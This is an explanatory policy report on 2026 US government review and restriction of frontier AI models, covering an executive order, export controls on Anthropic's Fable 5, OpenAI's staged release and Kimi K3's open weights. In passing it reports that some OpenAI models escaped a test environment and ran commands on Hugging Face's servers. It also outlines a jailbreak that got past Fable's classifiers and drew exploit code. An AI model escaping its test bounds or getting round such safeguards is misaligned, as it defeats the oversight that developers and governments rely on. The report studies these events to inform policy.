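Accounts of what changed the president's mind differ. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been the White House adviser on AI until March, raised the industry's concerns with Trump shortly before the planned signing. Sacks feared that a voluntary review could become compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also called to oppose the order. Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this and said that each man had spoken to Trump only after the decision (The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports both versions). Some sources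 for Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said the reason was that several chief executives could not attend.

OpenAI supported the order, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, though others in the industry opposed it. The main practical complaint was about how long the government would have access. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and companies pressed for 14, according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had written to Trump asking for compulsory tests.

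Twelve days later Trump signed an order that gave the government 30 days. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints the draft in full, and its section on access to models is almost word for word the one Trump signed. The only important change is the shorter period. The clause ruling out a licence was already in the draft, so the signed order added no new protection in response to Sacks's concern that review could become compulsory.

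### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

The order's third section gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the electronic intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to set up arrangements for access to new models in consultation with other officials. The government later completed a framework but did not publish it.

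Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting several other officials. Grammatically, this refers to setting the threshold, but Pillsbury, a law firm, reads it as also covering the decision on each model. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Because the benchmark is classified, a developer can't tell from public documents whether its model is covered, whereas it can under California's threshold, which is a number of computing operations. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so being able to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

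Under clause (b)(i), a developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered, but the order does not require it to ask. Because the standard is secret, asking is the only reliable way to find out, and by asking, the developer tells the government about its model.

Under clause (b)(ii), a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to protections for the developer's secrets. Many summaries misstate this. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*, for example, describes access up to 30 days before public release.

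The difference matters because a company may give a model to selected partners long before the public gets it. Suppose a developer plans to admit 50 banks and security firms on 1 September and to open sales on 1 November. If the 30 days are counted back from the partners' access, the government could start testing on 2 August, 91 days before the public launch. It would have to wait until 2 October, a month after the partners got the model, if they are counted back from the public launch. Anthropic had no plans for a general release of Mythos Preview, the model that prompted the order, so under the mistaken reading, which counts from the public launch, the government's 30 days would never have begun.

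Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company could offer two days and still be using the framework. The text sets no minimum time between the partners' access and the public's, and it does not specify how to count the days if a developer wants to sell its model to everyone at once.

Under clause (b)(iii), developers may work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access. The stated purposes are to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no selection criteria and gives rejected organisations no way to appeal. The company chose the users in Project Glasswing, whereas this clause lets officials help choose them. The clause therefore has the form of an access-based requirement, although developers may ignore it.

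Other parts of the order support wider access. Section 2 requires CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes. Officials could use a month's early access to start that work.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as the legal basis for a permission regime. But the clause does not forbid them to use some other power, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing legal authority. Later in June the government restricted two Anthropic models through export controls, which the clause does not mention.

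The order therefore creates pre-release access but leaves the release decision to the company. Like the draft, it does not specify what happens if testers find a model too dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other problems. Major developers might decline to take part, the secret threshold might be too narrow, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Government computers holding details of unreleased models and unfixed flaws would also be an attractive target for hackers.

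### Could a president compel developers to take part?

On 5 May, while the compulsory plan was still under discussion, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) examined whether a president could impose it without a new law. Dean Ball, the critic of model regulators, had by then worked as a White House adviser on AI, and Kevin Frazier teaches law at the University of Texas. They considered three statutes and thought none was likely to be enough.

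They quickly dismissed two laws, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because both would need readings so stretched that courts would probably reject them. The third, the Defense Production Act of 1950, is a more serious candidate because President Biden relied on it in a 2023 order to require tests of AI models. Trump withdrew that order in 2025.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act so that the government could get industry to produce what the country needed for defence. Ball and Frazier go through its main parts:

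- Title I lets the president make companies accept defence contracts and give them priority. A review of a commercial model before its public release is not a contract of that kind.
- Title III lets the government encourage production of critical materials with measures such as loan guarantees. It offers incentives, so it can't easily support a compulsory test.
- Title VII lets the government gather information from companies, including by taking testimony and inspecting their books and property. This is the closest fit, but its usual purpose is to find weak points in supply chains, and Ball and Frazier think that handing over a whole model goes well beyond that.

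Ball and Frazier call their review preliminary, and the administration had not set out a legal theory for them to test. The argument against Title VII is the least certain, since a request for test results looks much more like ordinary information-gathering than a demand for the model does. A president might therefore be able to compel a report but not a month of hands-on testing. Even if the government could compel testing, it would need further authority to prevent a release. Ball and Frazier also did not consider whether officials could restrict who uses a model, which the export controls did in June.

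Ball and Frazier instead proposed a voluntary test by CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, lasting two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI found a serious danger to computer networks, it would tell CISA, which could use an existing emergency fund to help states, cities and companies check and repair their systems. Developers would have a reason to agree, because no company wants to be blamed for a wave of attacks after skipping a federal test. Ball and Frazier give the example of a lab that releases a model that is strong at hacking a few days before an election, and the model is then blamed for a disputed result.

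This plan has two problems. First, to spend the emergency money, CISA's director must find that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that releasing a model like Mythos could easily cause significant harm, which is plausible, but a general rise in attacks may not count as a specific incident. Second, if disclosing and repairing a flaw can take up to 135 days, a three-week window could cover less than a sixth of that time. Defenders could strengthen passwords, close unused connections and repair the worst flaws, but most of the others would remain. The 90 days in the May draft would have suited repairs better than 30, but would have delayed developers three times as long.

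The signed order follows the same voluntary approach but puts different agencies in charge. Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to rely on published, objective evaluations. The order instead has the NSA set the threshold and keeps the benchmark secret. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass the test, and it keeps attackers from learning which skills officials fear most. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether the NSA treats companies equally.

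### Would the agencies be too slow?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, responded to Hassett's comparison with drugs. He objected that companies develop models in months, while American safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute added that developers had recently released six models in three months.

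At a rate of six models in three months, officials would be testing six at once if all of them were covered and each stayed with the government for 90 days. They would be testing two at once with a 30-day window, and about one with the 14 days that companies wanted. Cutting the window therefore helped the agencies as well as the developers. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so testing two at a time seems manageable, though the NSA's classified tests may take longer than the ones CAISI was used to.

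Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, accept that even the 90-day window would have put participating laboratories at a disadvantage, because they would release models later than laboratories that didn't take part. They think the threat from hacking justified the delay. They also argue that businesses may hesitate to use a new model if nobody has checked whether it exposes them to risk. Castro's comparison with aircraft is a much weaker objection to a capped, voluntary window than to Hassett's plan, under which a model could not have been released until someone had proved it safe.

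A delay could also do harm if it kept allied governments from testing a model. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that someone in the industry had raised this concern about the 90-day draft. The final text does not settle whether a body such as Britain's AI Security Institute counts as a trusted partner that should wait.

### Would officials use access as leverage?

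Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, argues that if a company needs the government's approval before it can earn anything from a model, officials can demand concessions. At first they might ask for safeguards against hacking. A later administration might ask the company to explain why its chatbot disagrees with federal policy. In a hypothetical case where a new model would earn $300 million a month, an official who can delay approval for a month can threaten the company with a $300 million loss without ever refusing approval.

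Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Castro points out that the dispute would have been very different if the government could have held up the release of all the company's new models.

Frazier and Rozenshtein concede that choosing trusted partners lets officials favour some companies over others, especially when the benchmark is secret. They reply that if the order were cancelled, officials would still ask for access in private, on terms that changed from case to case, and would improvise something harsher after a serious attack. A written procedure at least gives a company something to cite when an official asks for more.

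That reply is a good argument for having a procedure, but section 3 provides only part of one. It caps the testing period and states that it does not create a licensing requirement. It does not limit what officials may ask for during the 30 days, publish the standard or explain how officials choose partners. Both Loesel and Castro wanted voluntary testing through CAISI, so they disagree with the order's supporters mostly about who should run the tests and how openly. Their strongest objections are to the compulsory plan of early May.

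Castro also compares releasing a model to publishing, which the United States does not normally subject to prior approval. The White House made a similar point in a post after the signing, denying that the government was overseeing models and saying that doing so would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". The comparison fits a chatbot expressing opinions better than an agent taking over a network, but it is another reason a compulsory regime would probably be challenged in court.

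### Can a test foresee later uses?

Ion Stoica (2026), a Berkeley computer scientist and a founder of several AI and data companies, accepts tests before release as a baseline but objects to relying on them. His Fortune commentary, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that nobody can test a tool that hasn't been invented yet, and that a tester would also have to anticipate every harmful task and every setting in which a model might work.

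This is a strong objection to the general safety certification that Hassett's remark implied. The order calls for a narrower measure, of how well a model can hack. The Firefox test shows that developers can measure at least some of that skill before release, and the jump from 2 exploits to 181 was too large to miss. Software makers can act on such a warning without knowing who will attack them or how.

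A clean result is less informative. Mythos did better on the British tests when it had more computation, and a newer version did better again within weeks. A model that falls just below the NSA's threshold on 1 August may exceed it by September if someone gives it better tools. Testing once before release is most useful for identifying models that are already plainly dangerous, and officials would have to test the others again.

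### Did China's registry become a licence?

Loesel also cites China's registry of algorithms, which he says began as a light duty to file after launch and became a licence when regulators started withholding approval. If the same thing happened in the United States, the order's promise of a voluntary system would not last.

The early history supports this account. ChinaTalk explains that Chinese rules that took effect in 2022 required certain services that recommend content to file within ten working days of starting operation. The 2023 rules on generative AI repeated this duty almost word for word, but regulators added a much more demanding process for chatbots and similar public services. Before launch, a company opens test accounts for provincial officials to try the model, and it may have to retrain the model several times until they are satisfied. Chinese lawyers told ChinaTalk that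 the procedures kept changing and that practice had moved ahead of the written law.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) confirms from official documents that the Chinese system works as approval before a product enters the market, and that failure to meet its requirements can prevent deployment. The paper distinguishes simple registration, which mainly keeps a record and involves no substantive prior approval, from filing, which requires a security assessment and ends with an official number. The difference may explain part of the disagreement between Angela Huyue Zhang and Matt Sheehan over whether the system amounts to licensing. A large model offered to the public needs permission, while services that need only simple registration do not in any meaningful sense.

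The registry is also a tool of industrial policy. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues more broadly that the Chinese rules give the public little protection and help the industry. So the registry is evidence that a filing duty can turn into a licence, but not that the licence has seriously harmed Chinese AI.

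Loesel is right that officials can change a system like this without changing much of the text, and the American disclaimer would not by itself prevent that. But Chinese companies had a legal duty to file from the start, so regulators could turn filing into licensing just by refusing to accept the paperwork. A US developer can ignore the 30-day window without filing anything. To make it wait, officials would need other leverage, such as its government contracts, which Castro thought they might use, or a different law.

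## June and July 2026: the US government restricts two companies' models

Ten days after President Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new model to a few customers at officials' request.

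### Fable's three days on sale

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a few Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went on sale to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

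The government had reviewed Fable before its release, and a source close to Anthropic said officials knew the date and did not object. But relations were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of these additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic says it cut the company off quickly when the government asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

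On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that the company's researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

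Accounts of the next day differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and did not describe the threat. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". In three calls that day, Dario Amodei defended the safeguards and asked for more time and information, but did not agree to withdraw the models.

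Judging by the times, both accounts could be partly true. A 90-minute deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2.30, but the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21, so Anthropic had nearly three hours more than the deadline allowed. That was still very little time to examine a security flaw and agree on a remedy. Customers had lost access by about 10 p.m.

### A licence requirement sent by letter

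The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department, can require a company to get a licence for a particular export by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

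Export rules can apply to people inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in California, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter therefore covered foreign nationals everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

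This was legally a permission regime for foreign users, but in practice it applied to Americans too, because Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

The legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia and China, but restricted people of every foreign nationality. A more basic problem is that users receive Fable's answers but never see its weights or source code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that legislators did not think existing law covered it.

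The government could reply that a foreign company might copy a model's skills by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Rozenshtein also suggests that an answer explaining how to attack a computer might count as controlled technology. That theory could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's safeguards could not block those answers. Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground".

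### What Amazon's researchers had found

Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, but officials gave reasons in phone calls and to reporters. They said that the jailbreak gave users access to dangerous hacking skills, that the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings, and that Anthropic was not taking the matter seriously. David Sacks, who had opposed the June order, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable.

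Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaw as much less serious. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its faults, and it had turned up a few minor weaknesses that were already known. But on 30 June the company said that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a weakness.

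By then Anthropic had repeated the work with other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Every model it tried, including the small and much older Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

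These tests are good evidence that the particular findings were not dangerous, but weaker evidence about the safeguards. A bypass that has produced only routine work so far might later produce something worse, and Fable had more dangerous skills behind its safeguards than GPT-5.5 did. An administration official made roughly this argument when explaining that other models did not face controls because they did not surpass "the bar that Mythos set". But to support a ban, officials needed some sign that the bypass reached Fable's more dangerous skills, and they have not published any.

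Anthropic also reported that CAISI researchers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had banned the model.

### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of roughly 100 American companies and agencies, and to their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign staff could also use the model again. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

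The version with fewer safeguards came back first, which makes sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than they trusted classifiers.

Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also makes Fable refuse harmless programming requests more often. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models, and Fable went back on sale the next day. Anthropic's foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos, while the company and the government discussed wider access.

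Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to work with government testers, and provide a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, so it is hard to tell how much the company conceded because of the ban. But when Lutnick allowed Mythos back on 26 June, he cited a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases.

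### OpenAI's thirteen days

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic withdrew Fable. In late June two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to start with a small group of approved customers. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*). Lutnick also wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

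Based on its own tests, OpenAI rated the model below the company's highest category of hacking risk. The model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and built parts of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working exploit on its own.

On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 organisations, a figure from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI sent names to the government and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). The company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and foreign partners. It said it had agreed because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks".

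CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light". The public launch followed on 9 July.

### Did OpenAI need permission?

A White House official rejected the phrase "green light", telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*). The official said companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models, and pointed to the June order's clause ruling out a licence.

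Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues that officials were nevertheless deciding what standards a model had to meet, who could have it early and when the public could have it. In his view, these steps together amounted to a licensing regime, even though no single one did, because companies had seen what happened to Anthropic. The export controls worked as an implicit threat to any developer that refused a request.

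Conner can't show that this threat changed OpenAI's decision. The company was already cooperating before the Fable ban, it called the limited release a voluntary step, and it had its own reasons to be careful with a model that was good at hacking. But OpenAI's explanation supports him, because a company that felt free to release its model would not need a "path" to releasing it.

One official told Axios in June that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. In July a congressman asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the June order, according to S&P Global (2026). This answer is hard to reconcile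 with the White House's claim that the decision rested entirely with the companies.

The description "de facto licensing" therefore fits models with hacking skills close to those of Mythos, but the two cases don't show that developers needed consent for less capable models. Calling the system a licence doesn't settle whether officials were right to restrict these two models. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

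### The case for acting

Anthropic itself had said publicly in April that a model like this was too dangerous to sell to the public. Fable was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so the public's protection depended on Fable's safeguards. Anthropic admitted that nobody could make these perfect and that someone would probably eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking skills. So when a major investor in Anthropic and several other firms reported a problem within two days of release, officials had good reason to take it seriously.

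The government also had reason to hurry. Taking a model offline for a weekend does limited damage and the government can reverse it, whereas criminals using a serious jailbreak to break into banks or hospitals that weekend could have done irreversible harm. Export controls were available at once, while a new law would have taken months. Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that such controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of civilian product with military uses that they exist to govern.

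This is a good case for a short emergency pause, but it weakens with each day without published evidence. Fable stayed off the market for more than two weeks after Anthropic's engineers arrived in Washington to discuss the flaw. Only days before the ban, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with outside assessment and protection against arbitrary decisions. Anthropic repeated on 12 June that it supported such a power if a law made the process fair and transparent.

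### Customers and allies

Much of the criticism concerned people who had no part in the dispute. Before the ban, Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, was already arguing that people should own their AI systems instead of renting them, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why the AI Policy Debate Should Focus More on the Harness* (2026). In *AI Shouldn’t Require a Permission Slip*, he writes that the ban taught American companies "they'd been renting permission all along". He still thinks the most advanced models are worth renting for some of a company's work, but not for the other 90 per cent.

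The immediate disruption was smaller than his phrase might suggest, because Fable was three days old and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But his point about dependence holds even if the government never intervenes again, since a supplier can also withdraw a model for its own reasons.

Foreign customers had more cause for alarm. Chatham House reports that Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but that the EU lost it days later. It argues that shutting out allied governments' testing institutes reduces what everyone knows about the models without making the United States better prepared for an attack. Defenders abroad could not use Mythos to look for flaws in their own systems, some of which probably run the same software as American ones.

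The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* also complained of the policy's "unpleasant nationalistic tinge" and accused the government of making up rules "on the fly". It did not object to testing or to releasing models in stages. It argued that elected leaders should decide how much risk to accept, and that an industry body under government supervision, like those in finance and electric power, should evaluate the models. It also warned that regulators might hold back several generations of models and then release them all at once, leaving society no time to adapt. Delays would have to be much longer than two or three weeks to cause that problem.

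RUSI worried more about each company negotiating alone. Without a shared standard, officials can press one developer harder than another, and a company already in dispute with the Pentagon is badly placed to resist. RUSI contrasted this with the EU, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under published legal powers. It proposed agreeing quickly on a few published criteria for what triggers a review and who counts as a trusted partner, and leaving the detailed standards for later.

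Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who supports regulating frontier models, called case-by-case decisions by the White House "maximally" the wrong approach. In *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*, he blames people who had spent years opposing any law or preparation, which left officials with no procedure when a dangerous model arrived. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* draws the opposite lesson, arguing that the government had imposed the preclearance its own order disclaimed and that any later administration could use the same power. Both explanations fit the facts, but Mowshowitz and R Street disagree about whether a better law would restrain officials or give them another tool.

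### Scoring the case against permission regimes

The table tests the main objections to permission regimes against the two cases.

| Test | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 | Does it support the critics? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of delay | Fable, 18 days; Mythos, 14 days for approved organisations and at least 18 for others | 13 days for the public | Only slightly |
| Published standard | None | None | Yes |
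| Reasons given | None in the letter; officials explained themselves in calls and to the press | "Mythos-like" capability, according to an unnamed source | Mostly |
| Appeal | The company could apply for a licence or sue, but had no published criteria to cite | There was no formal decision to appeal against | Yes |
| Equal treatment | GPT-5.5 stayed on sale although it could reproduce the findings | Officials made a request instead of issuing an order | Partly |
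| Evidence of harm prevented | None published; Anthropic closed one bypass | None published | Yes, on the public record |

The delays lasted from 12 June to 30 June for Fable and from 26 June to 9 July for GPT-5.6. Both were shorter than the 30 days that the order allows for testing. A licensing agency with a 90-day deadline could have taken five times as long as the Fable ban lasted. The procedure that some critics want, with published standards, written reasons and a right of appeal, would therefore probably be slower than the improvised one, unless the law set a very short deadline.

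The lack of a standard did more damage than the delay. On 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with 12 sets of questions. The questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) include what evidence he had, whether the department had tested all models against the same standard, and who could decide to restore access. A developer planning its next release would have needed the same answers. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work they need and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. But the proposal is one company's draft, and no official had to apply it.

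Going to court would probably have been too slow for Anthropic, which chose to negotiate. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, but the government lifted the controls a week later. A full case can take months. In the Pentagon dispute, the department declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and a federal judge struck down the designation on 27 August, 177 days later, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). A judge can suspend an order while a case continues, but even that takes time, which matters when a company is losing customers every day.

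That ruling is also relevant to whether the government treated the two companies equally, because the judge found that it had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights and wrote of an attempt to "punish and retaliate". But the ruling concerned a different department and decision, so it doesn't prove that Lutnick acted out of hostility. The Economist and Mowshowitz both noted that the request to OpenAI is evidence against a simple grudge. Still, OpenAI kept about 20 customers and faced no explicit penalty, while Anthropic had to cut off everyone or risk prosecution. Officials reached OpenAI before its launch and Anthropic after, which explains some of the difference but not why GPT-5.5 remained on sale throughout.

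Whether the Fable ban was worth its cost depends on how much harm it prevented. If Fable was worth $300 million a month, as in Loesel's hypothetical case, the 18-day ban cost about $180 million. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of harm and the ban would prevent half of it. The ban was then worth its cost if the chance of such an attack during those 18 days was above 0.36 per cent, or about 1 in 280. An official could reasonably have thought the chance was that high on the evening of 12 June. But if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, the ban prevented almost none of the harm, and no plausible chance of an attack would justify it. Officials may have secret evidence that the ban prevented more. Kessler told Congress that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, but the government has not published that evaluation.

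### Which predictions held

Sacks had feared in May that a voluntary review would become compulsory. The government took ten days to impose a compulsory restriction, though it used export law rather than the order he had opposed. He then defended the decision.

Castro's comparison with aircraft reviews was a poor guide to how long officials would hold up a model. Officials had reportedly demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, and Anthropic warned on 12 June that the same standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That did not happen either, because officials didn't keep to the standard and accepted a classifier that stops one known technique almost every time.

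Loesel's prediction that officials would use access as leverage was partly right. While Anthropic was trying to get the restrictions on its models lifted, it promised to provide the government with staff, computing power and earlier access. These promises all concerned security, and there is no public evidence that officials asked either company to change what its chatbot says about politics. Officials also did not move from concerns about hacking to unrelated economic complaints, as Ball had feared a regulator of models would. But Ball's fear was about how an agency changes over years, and a few weeks is too short to test it.

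Frazier and Rozenshtein had argued that a written procedure would make improvised and harsher measures less likely. The order did not prevent such measures in June, but its framework was still unfinished, so their argument had not yet been properly tested.

Mowshowitz misjudged how the Fable ban would end. He cited a prediction market that gave a 14 per cent chance of the government lifting the ban on foreign users by 30 June, and he expected Fable to return with checks on users' identity. The government lifted the ban on 30 June for both Americans and foreigners. He and Chatham House had better grounds for saying that limits on release do not slow development, since OpenAI could keep building its next model while the public waited. Anthropic was a partial exception, because its foreign employees could not use the company's best models for two weeks, and it may have needed some of those employees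 to repair the safeguards.

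## July 2026: open-weight models and the limits of permission

On 16 July 2026, a month after US export controls had taken Fable off the market, the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched its Kimi K3 model and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. Moonshot did not need a US licence, and the US government had no power to delay the release. K3 also gave new urgency to the older question of whether a government should check a model before its developer publishes the weights, since nobody can take them back.

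### Eleven days in July

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* acknowledges that the model trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but reports that it beat the other models tested. Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, suggests that this is one reason to release the weights, since other companies can then run K3 on their own machines and spread it further than Moonshot could.

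Until the weights came out, people could use K3 only through Moonshot's apps and its paid interface. During those eleven days Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested the model together and published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their ExploitBench test uses 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's V8 engine and tracks how far a model gets towards exploiting each one. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2 per cent, while the leading American models averaged 76.2. K3 also took over the 32-step simulated company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Mythos Preview had managed three in the spring. K3's safeguards did not block the attacks, and the model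 helped with them "without pushback", according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These results were public by 24 July. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned, according to *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (Chang, 2026). So two governments had learned roughly what a licensing agency would want to know before the irreversible step, but could only warn people. Moonshot's own licence limits what users may do with the weights, which may restrain a company that fears a lawsuit but not a criminal.

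American law could restrict K3 only in limited ways. Kristian Stout, who writes on technology law, reviews the government's options in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026). The government could stop its own agencies from buying K3, restrict services that provide it, or put Moonshot on the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence before supplying the company with certain goods and software. None of these measures would stop an American from downloading the model, which is a free file. If the president tried to ban the file itself under emergency economic powers, Moonshot's defenders would cite an exemption for "informational materials", which courts relied on when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

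*Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI* (2026) reports that David Sacks responded to the launch with "This is how you lose the AI race" and blamed American regulation. K3 shows that American restrictions don't bind a Chinese developer, but it is poor evidence that those restrictions helped Moonshot, because delaying two American models by two or three weeks cannot explain how Moonshot came to build K3.

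A licence for release would also not cover unreleased models. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation and run commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A licence could have applied to that test only if it also covered development.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a given open-weight model and counting the months between their releases. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports how models did on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then on longer attacks against simulated networks. It was published just before AISI could test K3. The table also includes AISI's later result for K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

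| Open-weight model | Closed model it roughly matched | Kind of test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Short tasks | 5 months |
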